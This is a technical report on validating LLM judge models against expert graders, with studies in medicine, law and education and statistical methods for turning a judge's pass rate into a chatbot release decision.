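Real judges show such shifts. On one criterion in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the rank correlation was 0.70, but the judge's scores averaged 3.50 out of 5 and the human raters' averaged 4.59. With a pass mark of 4, the average response would pass if the human raters scored it but fail if the judge did. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) therefore reports the average size of the judge's errors alongside the rank correlation. Both measures are necessary because a judge whose marks are close to the human ones on average may still fail to separate good work from poor.

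*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested judges against a real pass mark. Its judge scored solutions to German law exams from 0 to 100, with 50 needed to pass. On 45 solutions, the judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the average of three human reviewers, and on average it was as strict as they were. But a typical score was 10.8 points off, enough to move many middling solutions across the pass mark, and kappa for the pass or fail verdict was 0.60. Five other judges differed in strictness but ranked the 12 AI systems in the study almost identically to the first, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. A team could use any of the six to find the best system, but the share of solutions that passed would depend on the judge.

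### Forming a reference from several experts

All of these statistics need an expert verdict to compare with the judge's. Experts often disagree when they grade the same response. Nagl and colleagues cite a study in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.5 points apart on average.

Disagreements between experts are usually settled by majority vote. Suppose three experts grade the 200 responses in the worked case. All three accept 120 responses, two accept another 30, one accepts 20, and nobody accepts the remaining 30. By majority vote, 150 responses are acceptable, or 75%. If the team required all three experts to agree, only 120 would be, or 60%. The team therefore has to specify how it combines the experts' votes when it sets a release bar, since the same chatbot could meet a 70% bar under one rule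 and miss it under the other.

A team can also let a senior expert decide the label, as in Husain's procedure. Nagl and colleagues collected both kinds of label by having the person who wrote each exam task grade the solutions separately from the three reviewers. They excluded the task writers when measuring how well reviewers agreed, because the writers knew the intended solution.

The third option is to keep all the labels. A response that two of three experts accept then counts as disputed, and a judge that rejects it agrees with the third. *Beyond correlation* (2024) points out that a single overall correlation can hide a judge's errors when the human labels are uncertain, so it examines the certain and uncertain cases separately.

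Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, question the forced choice between two verdicts. A rater who thinks both "yes" and "no" are reasonable must pick one, and a judge model may pick the other. They suggest letting raters select every verdict they consider reasonable. When they used five commercial models to rate toxic comments, the judge chosen by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by theirs. Toxicity is an unusually ambiguous criterion, so the difference may be smaller for a precise rubric.

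### The alternative annotator test

A judge can't be expected to agree with all the experts if they disagree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether the judge represents the group as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled. We can illustrate the steps with the three experts above and the judge that passes everything, which should fail the test.

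The test first leaves out one expert, A, and compares both A and the judge with the other two experts. On each response, either A or the judge wins by agreeing with more of those two, and a tie counts for both. If the experts dissent equally often, the judge wins on the 10 responses that A alone rejects, and A wins on the 30 that all three experts reject. They tie on the other 160, including the 120 that everyone accepts. The judge therefore does at least as well as A on 170 of the 200 responses (0.85), and A does at least as well as the judge on 190 (0.95).

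Because a judge costs less than a human, Calderon and colleagues next subtract an allowance, ε, from the human's figure. They suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves the most money. They then use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's figure is significantly above the reduced human figure. In the example, the judge is 0.10 behind A and the allowance is 0.20. The result is significant (t = −3.2, p < 0.001), so the judge beats A.

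The test repeats this for experts B and C. Each comparison adds another chance of a false win, and the comparisons are not independent because they use the same labels. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure corrects for this by requiring smaller p-values. With three experts, all three wins count only if the largest p-value is below 0.027 rather than 0.05. The judge passes the whole test if it beats at least half of the experts.

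In the example, the judge that passes everything beats all three experts, so it passes the test. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. In one of their datasets, 89% of the summaries had the top score for consistency, and a model that always gave the top score would have passed. Their correction gives more weight to items with the rarer label. With it, the judge in the example falls about 0.25 behind each expert and fails. A team whose chatbot is mostly good should always use the corrected test.

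Calderon and colleagues ran the uncorrected test on ten datasets with up to six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives the results for plain prompts without examples.

| Dataset and task | Annotators | Allowance | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTeen: emotional support in replies to queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench: better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
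| SummEval: quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing: questions about climate articles | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts: quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Lesion: features of skin lesions in images | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| WAX: relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A: sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
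| CEBaB-S: star ratings of restaurants | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| KiloGram: descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

With better prompts, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was MT-Bench, which teams usually cite as a reason to trust judge models. In the table, judges passed only 2 of 18 attempts against experts, despite the larger allowance, and 23 of 38 against other annotators. However, the models are old and the MT-Bench sample was small.

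In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a revised method. It replaces one human label per item with the judge's and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. To pass, a judge may increase the humans' disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, by at most 10%. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each judge. The method also handles the worked example better. Replacing one expert's label with an automatic pass would lower alpha from 0.57 to about 0.20, far more than the permitted fall of 0.04. Omar and colleagues recommend the method only where the humans' own alpha is at least 0.2, because below 0.1 even a judge that answers at random can pass.

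A team should run either test on responses from a chatbot, because a release test consists entirely of machine-written answers. In the law study, the main judge passed the alternative annotator test against the task authors on solutions written by people, beating 60% of the reviewers, but it beat none on solutions written by language models. The samples were too small for this difference to be conclusive.

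A judge model can pass the agreement test by agreeing with the expert group as closely as any single expert does, and still be unsuitable for a release decision. Over 1,000 responses, different experts' mistakes partly cancel out, but a lenient judge model is lenient on every response, which can push the chatbot's pass rate over the release threshold.

### Why fixed cut-offs do not fit a release decision

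Many teams would like a simple threshold, such as 80% agreement or a kappa of 0.70. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) requires a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80, following a convention that calls this "very strong". But such labels vary between papers. *AdversaBench* calls a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8 moderate, while the study of responses to users with psychosis calls 0.68 substantial.

A bigger problem is that these thresholds don't reflect how serious each error is. Suppose a strict judge grades the same 200 responses and makes 28 errors, as many as the lenient judge, but mostly of the opposite kind.

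| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bad responses passed | 25 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Good responses failed | 3 of 150 | 25 of 150 |
| Raw agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| J | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Judge pass rate (experts: 75%) | 86% | 64% |
| Total cost if a false pass costs 10 and a false fail 1 | 253 | 55 |
| Total cost if a false pass costs 1 and a false fail 10 | 55 | 253 |

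Both judges reach 80% agreement but fall short of a kappa of 0.70. For a chatbot that advises on medication, the strict judge is much better, because a false pass may hurt a patient, while a false fail takes an expert a few minutes to reread. Users of a tool that suggests headlines can discard a bad suggestion in a second, but developers may spend hours on a failure that isn't real, so the lenient judge could be the better choice there.

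Choosing by J does not avoid the problem, because J has a built-in weighting of the two kinds of error. In this calibration set, one false pass lowers J by 1/50 and one false fail lowers it by 1/150, so a false pass counts three times as much. That ratio depends on the mix of responses in the set, not on the harm they might do.

A team can instead use the costs to set separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity, then check whether its calibration set is large enough to show that the judge meets them. If the team needs a specificity of 80%, catching 40 of 50 bad responses is not enough, because a somewhat worse judge could easily do that by luck. The judge would have to catch at least 45, which a judge with a true specificity of 80% would do only about 5% of the time.

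## Studies comparing judge models with experts

Researchers have compared judge models with experts mainly in medicine, where wrong answers can injure people and qualified graders are expensive. Agreement ranges from almost complete to little better than chance. Much of this variation is between criteria within the same study, so an overall agreement figure doesn't show a team which faults its judge would miss.

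### Conversations about suicide risk

Spring Health, a mental-health company, developed VERA-MH to test how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. A language model plays the user, and a judge model grades the conversation. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compares the judge's grades with clinicians'. The researchers generated 90 conversations with three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3), using ten user profiles that ranged from no suicide risk to immediate risk.

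The rubric's five parts cover whether the chatbot notices signs of risk, asks about them directly, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of AI. Graders rate each part as best practice, flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone, high potential for harm, or not relevant to the conversation. The worst fault decides the rating, so a chatbot that gives plenty of sensible advice but no crisis line when the user needs one is rated as having a high potential for harm.

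Six clinicians with 8 to 21 years of experience graded the conversations without knowing which chatbot was in each one. Three clinicians graded each conversation. All three gave the same rating in 75% of the 450 cases, and their alpha was 0.77. Four judge models then graded the conversations using the same form. GPT-4o had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus, and the other three judges had alphas between 0.77 and 0.82.

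The judges did less well on the ratings that matter most. The clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm" in 106 cases, and the judges caught 82 to 90 of them (77% to 85%). This percentage is their specificity if only harmful ratings count as unacceptable, although Bentley and colleagues call it sensitivity. A team that picked its judge by alpha would have chosen Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest alpha, 0.82, but missed 24 harmful cases, more than any other judge. GPT-5.2 missed the fewest, 16, with an alpha of 0.78. The differences in alpha are within the margin of error.

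Leaving aside "not relevant" ratings, GPT-4o was stricter than the clinicians in 25 of 380 cases and more lenient in another 25. But on the limits of AI, it found a high potential for harm in only 3 of 90 conversations (3%), while the clinicians gave that rating 37 times out of 270 (14%). The clinicians gave 27 of those 37 ratings because the chatbot had diagnosed the user with a specific mental-health condition, a reason the judge gave only once. Developers who read only the conversations that this judge failed would hardly notice that their chatbot was diagnosing people.

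Agreement also depended on which chatbot the judge was grading. GPT-4o's alpha with the clinicians was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. A judge may favour its own model. However, the clinicians also agreed with each other most when rating GPT-4o, and practice rounds had suggested that longer, more varied replies were harder to rate consistently. These figures are rough because there were only 30 conversations per chatbot.

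The clinicians may have agreed with each other more than other clinicians would, because all six worked for Spring Health, trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Even so, when two of them disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other. The simulated users are another weakness. Clinicians' ratings of how openly the users disclosed their distress matched the intended level only 37% of the time. Vague hints are the hardest signs of risk to detect, so a test that doesn't control them well may be easier than real conversations.

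### Patients' questions in three specialties

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result with real patients, from a Mayo Clinic study of an assistant that answers questions before and after surgery. Two physicians independently classified each of 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. They first decided whether the question was within the assistant's scope, then whether the assistant had handled it correctly, which gave four possible classifications. The judge model followed the same steps and agreed with the physicians' classification 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85.

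For the simpler question of whether the assistant's response was correct, the results were as follows.

| | Judge model passes | Judge model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians accept | 878 | 50 | 928 |
| Physicians reject | 35 | 322 | 357 |
| Total | 913 | 372 | 1,285 |

The judge's sensitivity was 94.6% and its specificity 90.2%, so its J was 0.85. Its pass rate was 71.1%, about a point below the physicians' 72.2%. The two rates were close partly by coincidence, because the 50 good responses the judge failed roughly offset the 35 bad ones it passed. If a later version of the assistant gave 95% acceptable responses and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would pass only about 90%, because it would still fail 5.4% of the good responses but have far fewer bad ones to pass by mistake.

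The study's design probably contributed to the good result. The researchers refined the judge's prompt on 132 questions that physicians had made up, then froze it before testing it on the real exchanges. They also gave the judge approved clinical guidance to check answers against. They found that half of the 50 good responses the judge failed were relevant but didn't answer the patient's precise question, such as when a symptom should pass. Another ten told patients to call emergency services without addressing their concern. Some physicians might well have failed these responses too.

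Collaco and colleagues warn that the judge and the assistant could make the same mistakes. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge saw the passages that the assistant had retrieved, although it also had its own knowledge base. The margins of error are probably too narrow, because the analysis treated exchanges as independent even though each patient contributed about 11 on average.

Two studies that graded several criteria separately had more uneven results. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) collected questions about eye conditions from YouTube comments and had four language models answer them. Two judge models graded each answer, and a third broke ties. A senior ophthalmologist and a trainee then graded 640 of the answers. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*,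 Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to grade all 6,291 answers that ten German chatbots gave to people with rheumatic diseases. Two rheumatologists graded 100 of these. The studies used different statistics, kappa and Gwet's AC2, so their figures can be compared only within each field.

| Field and statistic | Criterion | Judge with first expert | Judge with second expert |
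|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmology (kappa) | Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| | Empathy | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| | Completeness | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Rheumatology (AC2) | Safety | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| | Patient-centredness | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| | Correctness | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| | Completeness | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| | Patient-readiness | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| | Guideline adherence | 0.38 | not rated |
| | Difficulty of the question | 0.15 | 0.19 |

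In ophthalmology, the judges agreed with each doctor on accuracy more closely than the doctors agreed with each other (0.66). On completeness, the judges agreed with the doctors less closely than the doctors agreed with each other (0.57). The senior ophthalmologist had also written the reference answers that the judges used, which may have brought the judges closer to that doctor's standard. This does not fully explain the result, since the judges also agreed well with the trainee.

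The sample makes the ophthalmology judges look better than they would in ordinary use. The judges failed only about 5% of all 6,400 answers for accuracy, but the researchers chose a sample in which the judges had failed about half the answers, which tends to raise kappa. This selection also leaves out most of the answers the judges passed, where any errors they missed would be. A team that selects its calibration set this way has to give the passed answers more weight when it estimates specificity.

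The rheumatology figures have a similar problem. Wilhelmi and colleagues seem to have used the same 100 expert-graded answers to refine the judge's prompts and to measure its agreement with the experts, so agreement may be worse on new answers. The judge gave its top rating for patient-readiness to 22% of all the answers, whereas the two rheumatologists gave theirs to 93% and 86% of their sample. A team that relied on the judge and required the top rating for most answers would have rejected a chatbot that met this requirement in both experts' ratings.

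The near-perfect agreement on safety is the least informative figure in the table, because almost every answer was safe. If an expert considered 97 of 100 answers safe, a judge that called all 100 safe would score about 0.97 on AC1, the two-category version of the statistic. In the full set, the judge flagged 11 answers as potentially unsafe. Both rheumatologists agreed about one, which said that patients could take cortisone by injection under the skin during a flare-up. Nobody knows how many unsafe answers the judge missed among the other 6,280. Wilhelmi and colleagues recommend a separate test on a sample with more unsafe answers.

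*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of clinical studies, reaches the common conclusion that judge models are good at objective criteria and poor at subjective ones. In one of the studies, judge models from around 2024 matched clinicians on scientific consensus in 98% of cases but on empathy in only 49%. The ophthalmology judges, however, did as well on empathy as on accuracy. Newer models may explain this, but so may the rubric, which gave the top score for openly acknowledging the patient's feelings, something a grader can see in the text. Graders can easily disagree about completeness, although it sounds more objective, because they must first work out everything the patient was asking.

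### Comparisons across tasks and formats

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, built JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already graded. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. On datasets that sort items into categories such as "acceptable", GPT-4o's average kappa with the human labels was 0.28. Its kappa was 0.84 on a test of instruction-following but only 0.01 on medical safety. On datasets with graded scores, its average rank correlation with people's scores was 0.50. No model was best at everything, and asking models to reason step by step did not reliably help.

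Part of the poor result on safety comes from the method. When a model refused to answer or replied in the wrong form, the researchers substituted a random verdict, which pushes kappa towards zero. Models failed to give a usable answer particularly often on medical questions. Current models are also far more capable, so the scores are out of date. But the medical studies of 2026 support the finding that a judge can do well on one task and fail on another, since they found similar differences between criteria.

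For graded scores, every model in JUDGE-BENCH agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as language models perhaps do, but call this speculative. The experts and non-experts mostly graded different datasets, so the experts' tasks may have been harder. On DICES-350, a safety dataset that both groups labelled, GPT-4o agreed about equally poorly with each group (kappa of −0.20 and −0.22). The models also agreed more closely with people about human-written text than about machine-written text, which is a disadvantage when they are used to grade chatbots.

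Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, asked how many decisions would change if a judge model replaced a panel of experts. They tested six open-weight models, mostly from 2025, on German hospital documents using three kinds of grading, and selected the judge that best matched the experts for each kind.

| Kind of grading | What changed when the judge replaced the experts | 95% confidence interval |
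|---|---|---|
| Score on a scale | 57% of scores differed | 49% to 65% |
| Better of two texts | 42% of winners differed | 27% to 58% |
| Detecting errors | 10% of major or critical errors went unnoticed | 5% to 18% |

The first figure is less serious than it sounds, because a score counts as changed even if it moves by only one point, and individual experts often differ from their panel by that much. On the nursing summaries, most judges' average errors were no larger than a typical expert's. The direction of the errors is more worrying. On summaries of medical reports, the judge rated accuracy too high much more often than too low, by an average of 0.66 points. That could lift many inaccurate summaries over a pass mark.

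Detecting errors is the task closest to a release test, and the share of harmful errors caught ranged from 13% to 90% depending on the judge. The judge that caught 90%, a version of Qwen3 with detailed rules in its prompt, had the lowest overall agreement with the experts because it raised so many false alarms. A team that selected its judge by overall agreement would have rejected it. The same detailed rules made every model worse at scoring on a scale, while worked examples helped most of them, so a team can't assume that a prompt tuned for one kind of grading will suit another.

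Pakull and colleagues also report that judges diverged from experts most on cases where the experts were unanimous, which ought to be the easy ones. This is only weak evidence that judges fail on easy cases, because the study's measure compares the spread of the judge's scores with the spread of the experts' and penalises any deviation more heavily when all the experts gave the same score. The average size of the judges' errors also fell slightly as the experts' agreement rose.

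In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study in Rwanda by Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), five judge models and six clinicians graded about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians' average scores on 4 of 11 criteria, and weighted panels of judges matched them on at most 5. GPT-5 was much stricter than the clinicians, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more lenient. None of the judges detected demographic bias, and nearly all gave every answer a perfect score on that criterion. The clinicians found some answers biased, though they disagreed about which ones.

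The Rwandan prompts were deliberately simple and contained no local clinical guidelines, so a tuned judge might do better. Cost is the strongest argument for trying one, since the most expensive judge cost $0.12 per answer and the clinicians cost $9.17. The clinicians were also biased, as they tended to favour answers written by other clinicians more strongly than any judge tested favoured answers from its own model family.

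### Law and education

Comparisons with lawyers are fewer and smaller, but their results vary just as much. In *AppellateGen* (2026), a test of drafting appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. Their rank correlation with the judge model was 0.77 for whether the verdict was consistent but only 0.45 for consistency with the facts. For predicting whether the appeal court would overturn the decision, kappa was 0.45. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), most judge models reached a kappa of only 0.2 to 0.4 with a legal expert on whether extracted passages justified a ruling of the European Court of Human Rights. The study used only 30 documents, so these figures are uncertain.

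A detailed rubric seems to improve agreement between judge models and experts. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) breaks each case into separate legal issues, and a grader checks whether the answer handles each one. With these rubrics, commercial GPT and Gemini models agreed with lawyers at an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74, which was better than with a single score on a scale. The remaining errors were mostly lenient. The judge accepted legal concepts that resembled the right one but meant something different, a mistake that a client could not spot either.

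In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge model erred in the other direction, by being too strict. It agreed with human graders on 88.3% of answers to questions about statutes. It wrongly passed 0.9% of the answers and wrongly failed 10.8%, often because a correct answer lacked detail. As a result, it accepted 62% of the answers, while the human graders accepted 72%. The perioperative judge's agreement rate was only about five points higher, but its pass rate differed from the human graders' by one point instead of ten. The graders in the statute study were two of the paper's authors, who relied on official answers and not on legal training, so the result shows how well the judge matches careful readers rather than lawyers.

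Agreement between graders can depend on the criterion, and a team can't tell from a criterion's name how close that agreement will be. In education, three people graded the answers of the university policy chatbot in *Unjamming Deferrals*. Their alpha was 0.89 on whether an answer kept to the retrieved documents but 0.69 on whether it was correct. In rheumatology, by contrast, the judge agreed with the experts much more closely on correctness than on whether the guideline passages supported the answer.

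### What physicians disagree about

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in May 2025, is a large set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. A judge model, GPT-4.1, decides whether a response meets each criterion. To check the judge, the developers had physicians grade some of the same responses. Borgohain and Mariathas later analysed these grades, which comprise 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one response paired with one criterion, such as whether the chatbot should have asked for more information.

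Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.71 against the physicians. F1 combines precision and recall for one verdict, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians said that the response met the criterion 77% of the time, so a judge that always said "met" would score about 0.44. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme, so by this measure GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as another physician did.

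That standard is not very high, because HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. If they had judged at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%, so their alpha is a little below 0.4. The clinicians in the suicide-risk study, who shared an employer, trained together and received regular feedback, reached 0.77. Clinicians may therefore be able to agree much more closely than HealthBench's did, although the two tasks are quite different.

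Borgohain and Mariathas then tried to explain the disagreement. They first attributed 2.4% of the variation in all the verdicts to the physician's identity, 15.8% to the criterion, and 81.8% to everything else. They describe this last part as specific to the case, but it also includes differences in quality, since some responses meet a criterion and others don't. When they analysed disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 4% to 7% of it. Medical specialty, the wording of the criterion and the length of the response explained little or nothing.

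Missing information had a clearer effect. Other physicians had already marked which conversations left out context or used ambiguous wording, and which involved questions that medicine itself can't settle. The disagreement rates were:

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

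Physicians can apparently agree on how a chatbot should handle a medical question that has no settled answer, perhaps by explaining that the evidence is unclear. They agree less when they have to guess the patient's age, medication or intention. A team can reduce this disagreement by adding such details to its test questions, though it would still need some vague ones to see how the chatbot responds to them. The gain would be limited, because labels for these two kinds of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

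Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so how much can't be measured from its data. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same slide twice repeated their diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time. A judge model can't be expected to match an expert more closely than the expert matches their own earlier verdict.

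### Is "as good as another expert" good enough?

Some argue that a judge should be accepted if it agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other, because no better target exists. If two qualified physicians differ on a fifth of cases, a hospital would not criticise a colleague who differed from each of them equally often, so the same rate should be acceptable in a judge. Requiring closer agreement would mean requiring the judge to copy one physician's habits. In the suicide-risk study, adding the judge as a fourth grader only changed alpha from 0.77 to 0.76. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) reports that, in a simulated mediation test, legal experts had a kappa of only 0.34 with each other on how satisfied the parties would be, while the judges' kappa with the experts' majority ranged from 0.23 to 0.36. Both the experts and the judges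 did better on litigation risk.

This argument requires a fair comparison, but many studies compare the judge with a consensus of several experts and the experts only with each other, one by one. A consensus is more reliable than an individual, so it is easier for the judge to agree with. Suppose that three experts and a judge each make independent errors on 10% of responses. Two experts will agree 82% of the time, but the judge will agree with the experts' majority 88% of the time. The judge appears better than the experts although it is exactly as good. This could explain why, in the suicide-risk study, GPT-4o's alpha with the consensus (0.81) was higher than the alpha among the clinicians (0.77).

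The argument against relying on agreement is that it measures accuracy only if the graders make different mistakes. Two graders who are each wrong on 20% of responses will agree 68% of the time if their errors are independent and 100% of the time if their errors are identical. High agreement could therefore mean that both are right or that the same fluent but wrong answer misled them both. Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge that humans and models may agree in their comparison because they share biases.

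Experts and judge models can also make the same error because they rely on the same source. One rheumatology chatbot told a user that no drug in the JAK inhibitor class was approved for ankylosing spondylitis, a disease of the spine. It relied on a guideline written before regulators approved such drugs for the disease. An expert or judge model that checked the answer only against that guideline would have passed it.

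The Rwandan study gives better evidence that judge models share errors with each other. Average kappa was 0.53 between two judges, 0.32 between two clinicians, and 0.22 between a judge and a clinician. The judges therefore tended to score alike, and differently from the clinicians. They would fail by HealthBench's standard, since they agreed with clinicians less than clinicians agreed with each other. Williams and colleagues suggest that the rubrics may explain the contrast with HealthBench's results. HealthBench uses specific criteria that a response either meets or doesn't, while their study used general criteria scored from 1 to 5.

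*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), a Thai study, compared how three bar examiners and 26 judge models graded the same 15 essay answers. On two of the three questions, the examiners agreed well with one another, as did a panel of three leading judge models (alpha of 0.75 for each group). On the third question, some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decided the case. The official grading rules don't cover such answers, and two examiners gave them 6 to 8 points out of 10 while the third gave them 1 or 2.

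Of the 26 judges, 22 scored in or near the range of the two generous examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. The judges included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the pattern was not limited to old or small models. Only a handful of answers were in dispute, and the strict examiner may have been wrong. But if the Bar Council decided that the strict reading was correct, every judge would be wrong in the same direction, and adding more judges would not help. A team whose experts split like this should settle the rule and write it into the rubric before calibrating a judge.

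Experts also differ in overall strictness, which directly affects a release decision. In HealthBench, the 2.4% of variation that came from the physician's identity corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in the pass rate. One physician might accept 70% of responses and another 83%, enough to put the same chatbot on different sides of a release bar. Averaging over five physicians reduces the standard deviation to about 3 points. The judge models in the Rwanda study varied far more. Their odds of giving a higher score ranged from a third of the clinicians' odds for GPT-5 to almost six times those odds for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a judge model that is as good as another expert is therefore a weak guarantee for a release test, because a single expert would not be enough.

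Researchers can check for shared errors by planting mistakes, because they then know the right verdict without relying on anyone's opinion. In a study that Genovese and colleagues describe, researchers wrote 35 plausible answers that contradicted medical consensus. Five judge models caught them all, except for a single miss on a subtle error about a rare tropical disease. However, errors that people invent may be easier to notice than those a chatbot makes.

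Teams can also have another expert check verdicts against sources. Many review only the cases where the judge and the experts disagree, which can reveal experts' mistakes. In another study in the same review, a judge flagged that an answer about asthma included drugs for other conditions, which the human reviewer had missed. But reviewing only disagreements misses errors that the judge and the experts share. In the Mayo Clinic study, any shared errors would be among the 1,200 responses on which the judge and the physicians agreed, and a team would have to recheck a random sample of those to estimate how many there are.

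## From the judge's pass rate to a release decision

The team in the worked case has a judge pass rate of 90.8% and a release bar of 90%. The bar applies to the expert pass rate, so the team can't compare the two directly and first has to estimate how many of the 1,000 responses experts would have accepted, and how far off that estimate could be.

### Correcting the pass rate

The team's judge passed 908 of the 1,000 responses. It passes 98% of acceptable responses and 50% of unacceptable ones. If experts would accept 850 of the 1,000, the judge should pass 833 of those and 75 of the other 150, for a total of 908. The best estimate of the expert pass rate is therefore 85%.

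A formula gives the same answer without trial and error. It rearranges the earlier equation for the judge pass rate, y = (1 − specificity) + J × x, to find the expert pass rate x:

x = (y + specificity − 1) / J = (0.908 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.48 = 0.85

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, a 1978 formula that Lee and colleagues apply to judge models. They also show that a judge's uncorrected pass rate is too high whenever the expert pass rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is about 96% for this judge. Above that point, the judge wrongly fails more good responses than it wrongly passes bad ones, so its pass rate is too low.

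The correction can give impossible results. This judge fails 2% of good responses, so if it passed 99% of a test set, the formula would give an expert pass rate of 102%. Lee and colleagues cap such values at 100%. A small excess is probably due to chance, but a large one suggests that the judge's error rates have changed since the team measured them.

The same method works for rubrics with more than two grades, but it uses a table of error rates instead of sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided extreme grades on a six-point scale. Of 1,000 items, 250 deserved one of the top two grades. The judge gave those grades to about 200, and the correction raised the estimate to 252. But a six-point scale has 30 separate error rates to estimate instead of two, so it needs far more expert labels.

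### How uncertain the corrected figure is

The estimate of 85% depends on three measured quantities: the judge pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. Each comes from a limited sample. Lee and colleagues combine their uncertainties in one formula:

variance = [ y(1 − y)/n + (1 − x)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + x² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J²

Here n is the number of test responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unacceptable and acceptable responses in the calibration set. In the worked example, the three terms inside the brackets are as follows.

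| Estimated quantity | Sample | Term | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge pass rate | 1,000 test responses | 0.000084 | 28.8% |
| Specificity | 50 unacceptable responses | 0.000113 | 38.7% |
| Sensitivity | 150 acceptable responses | 0.000094 | 32.5% |

The terms add up to 0.00029. Dividing by J² (0.23) gives a variance of 0.00126, so the standard error is 3.55 percentage points. A simple 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 78% to 92%. The version may well be below the bar, but the data don't rule out that it is slightly above it.

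The largest term comes from the 50 unacceptable responses, even though the formula multiplies it by the square of the share of unacceptable responses, here 15%. Grading more responses with the judge reduces only the first term, so even with an unlimited test set, the interval would run from 79% to 91%.

Dividing by J² widens the margin the most, since a J of 0.48 roughly doubles the standard error. If the team doubled its calibration set to 400 responses, the margin would shrink from 7.0 points to 5.6. If it instead improved the judge's specificity to 80% and calibrated it on 200 responses, the margin would be 4.2 points. Improving a weak judge can therefore narrow the margin more than collecting additional labels, although the team needs fresh labels to measure the improved judge.

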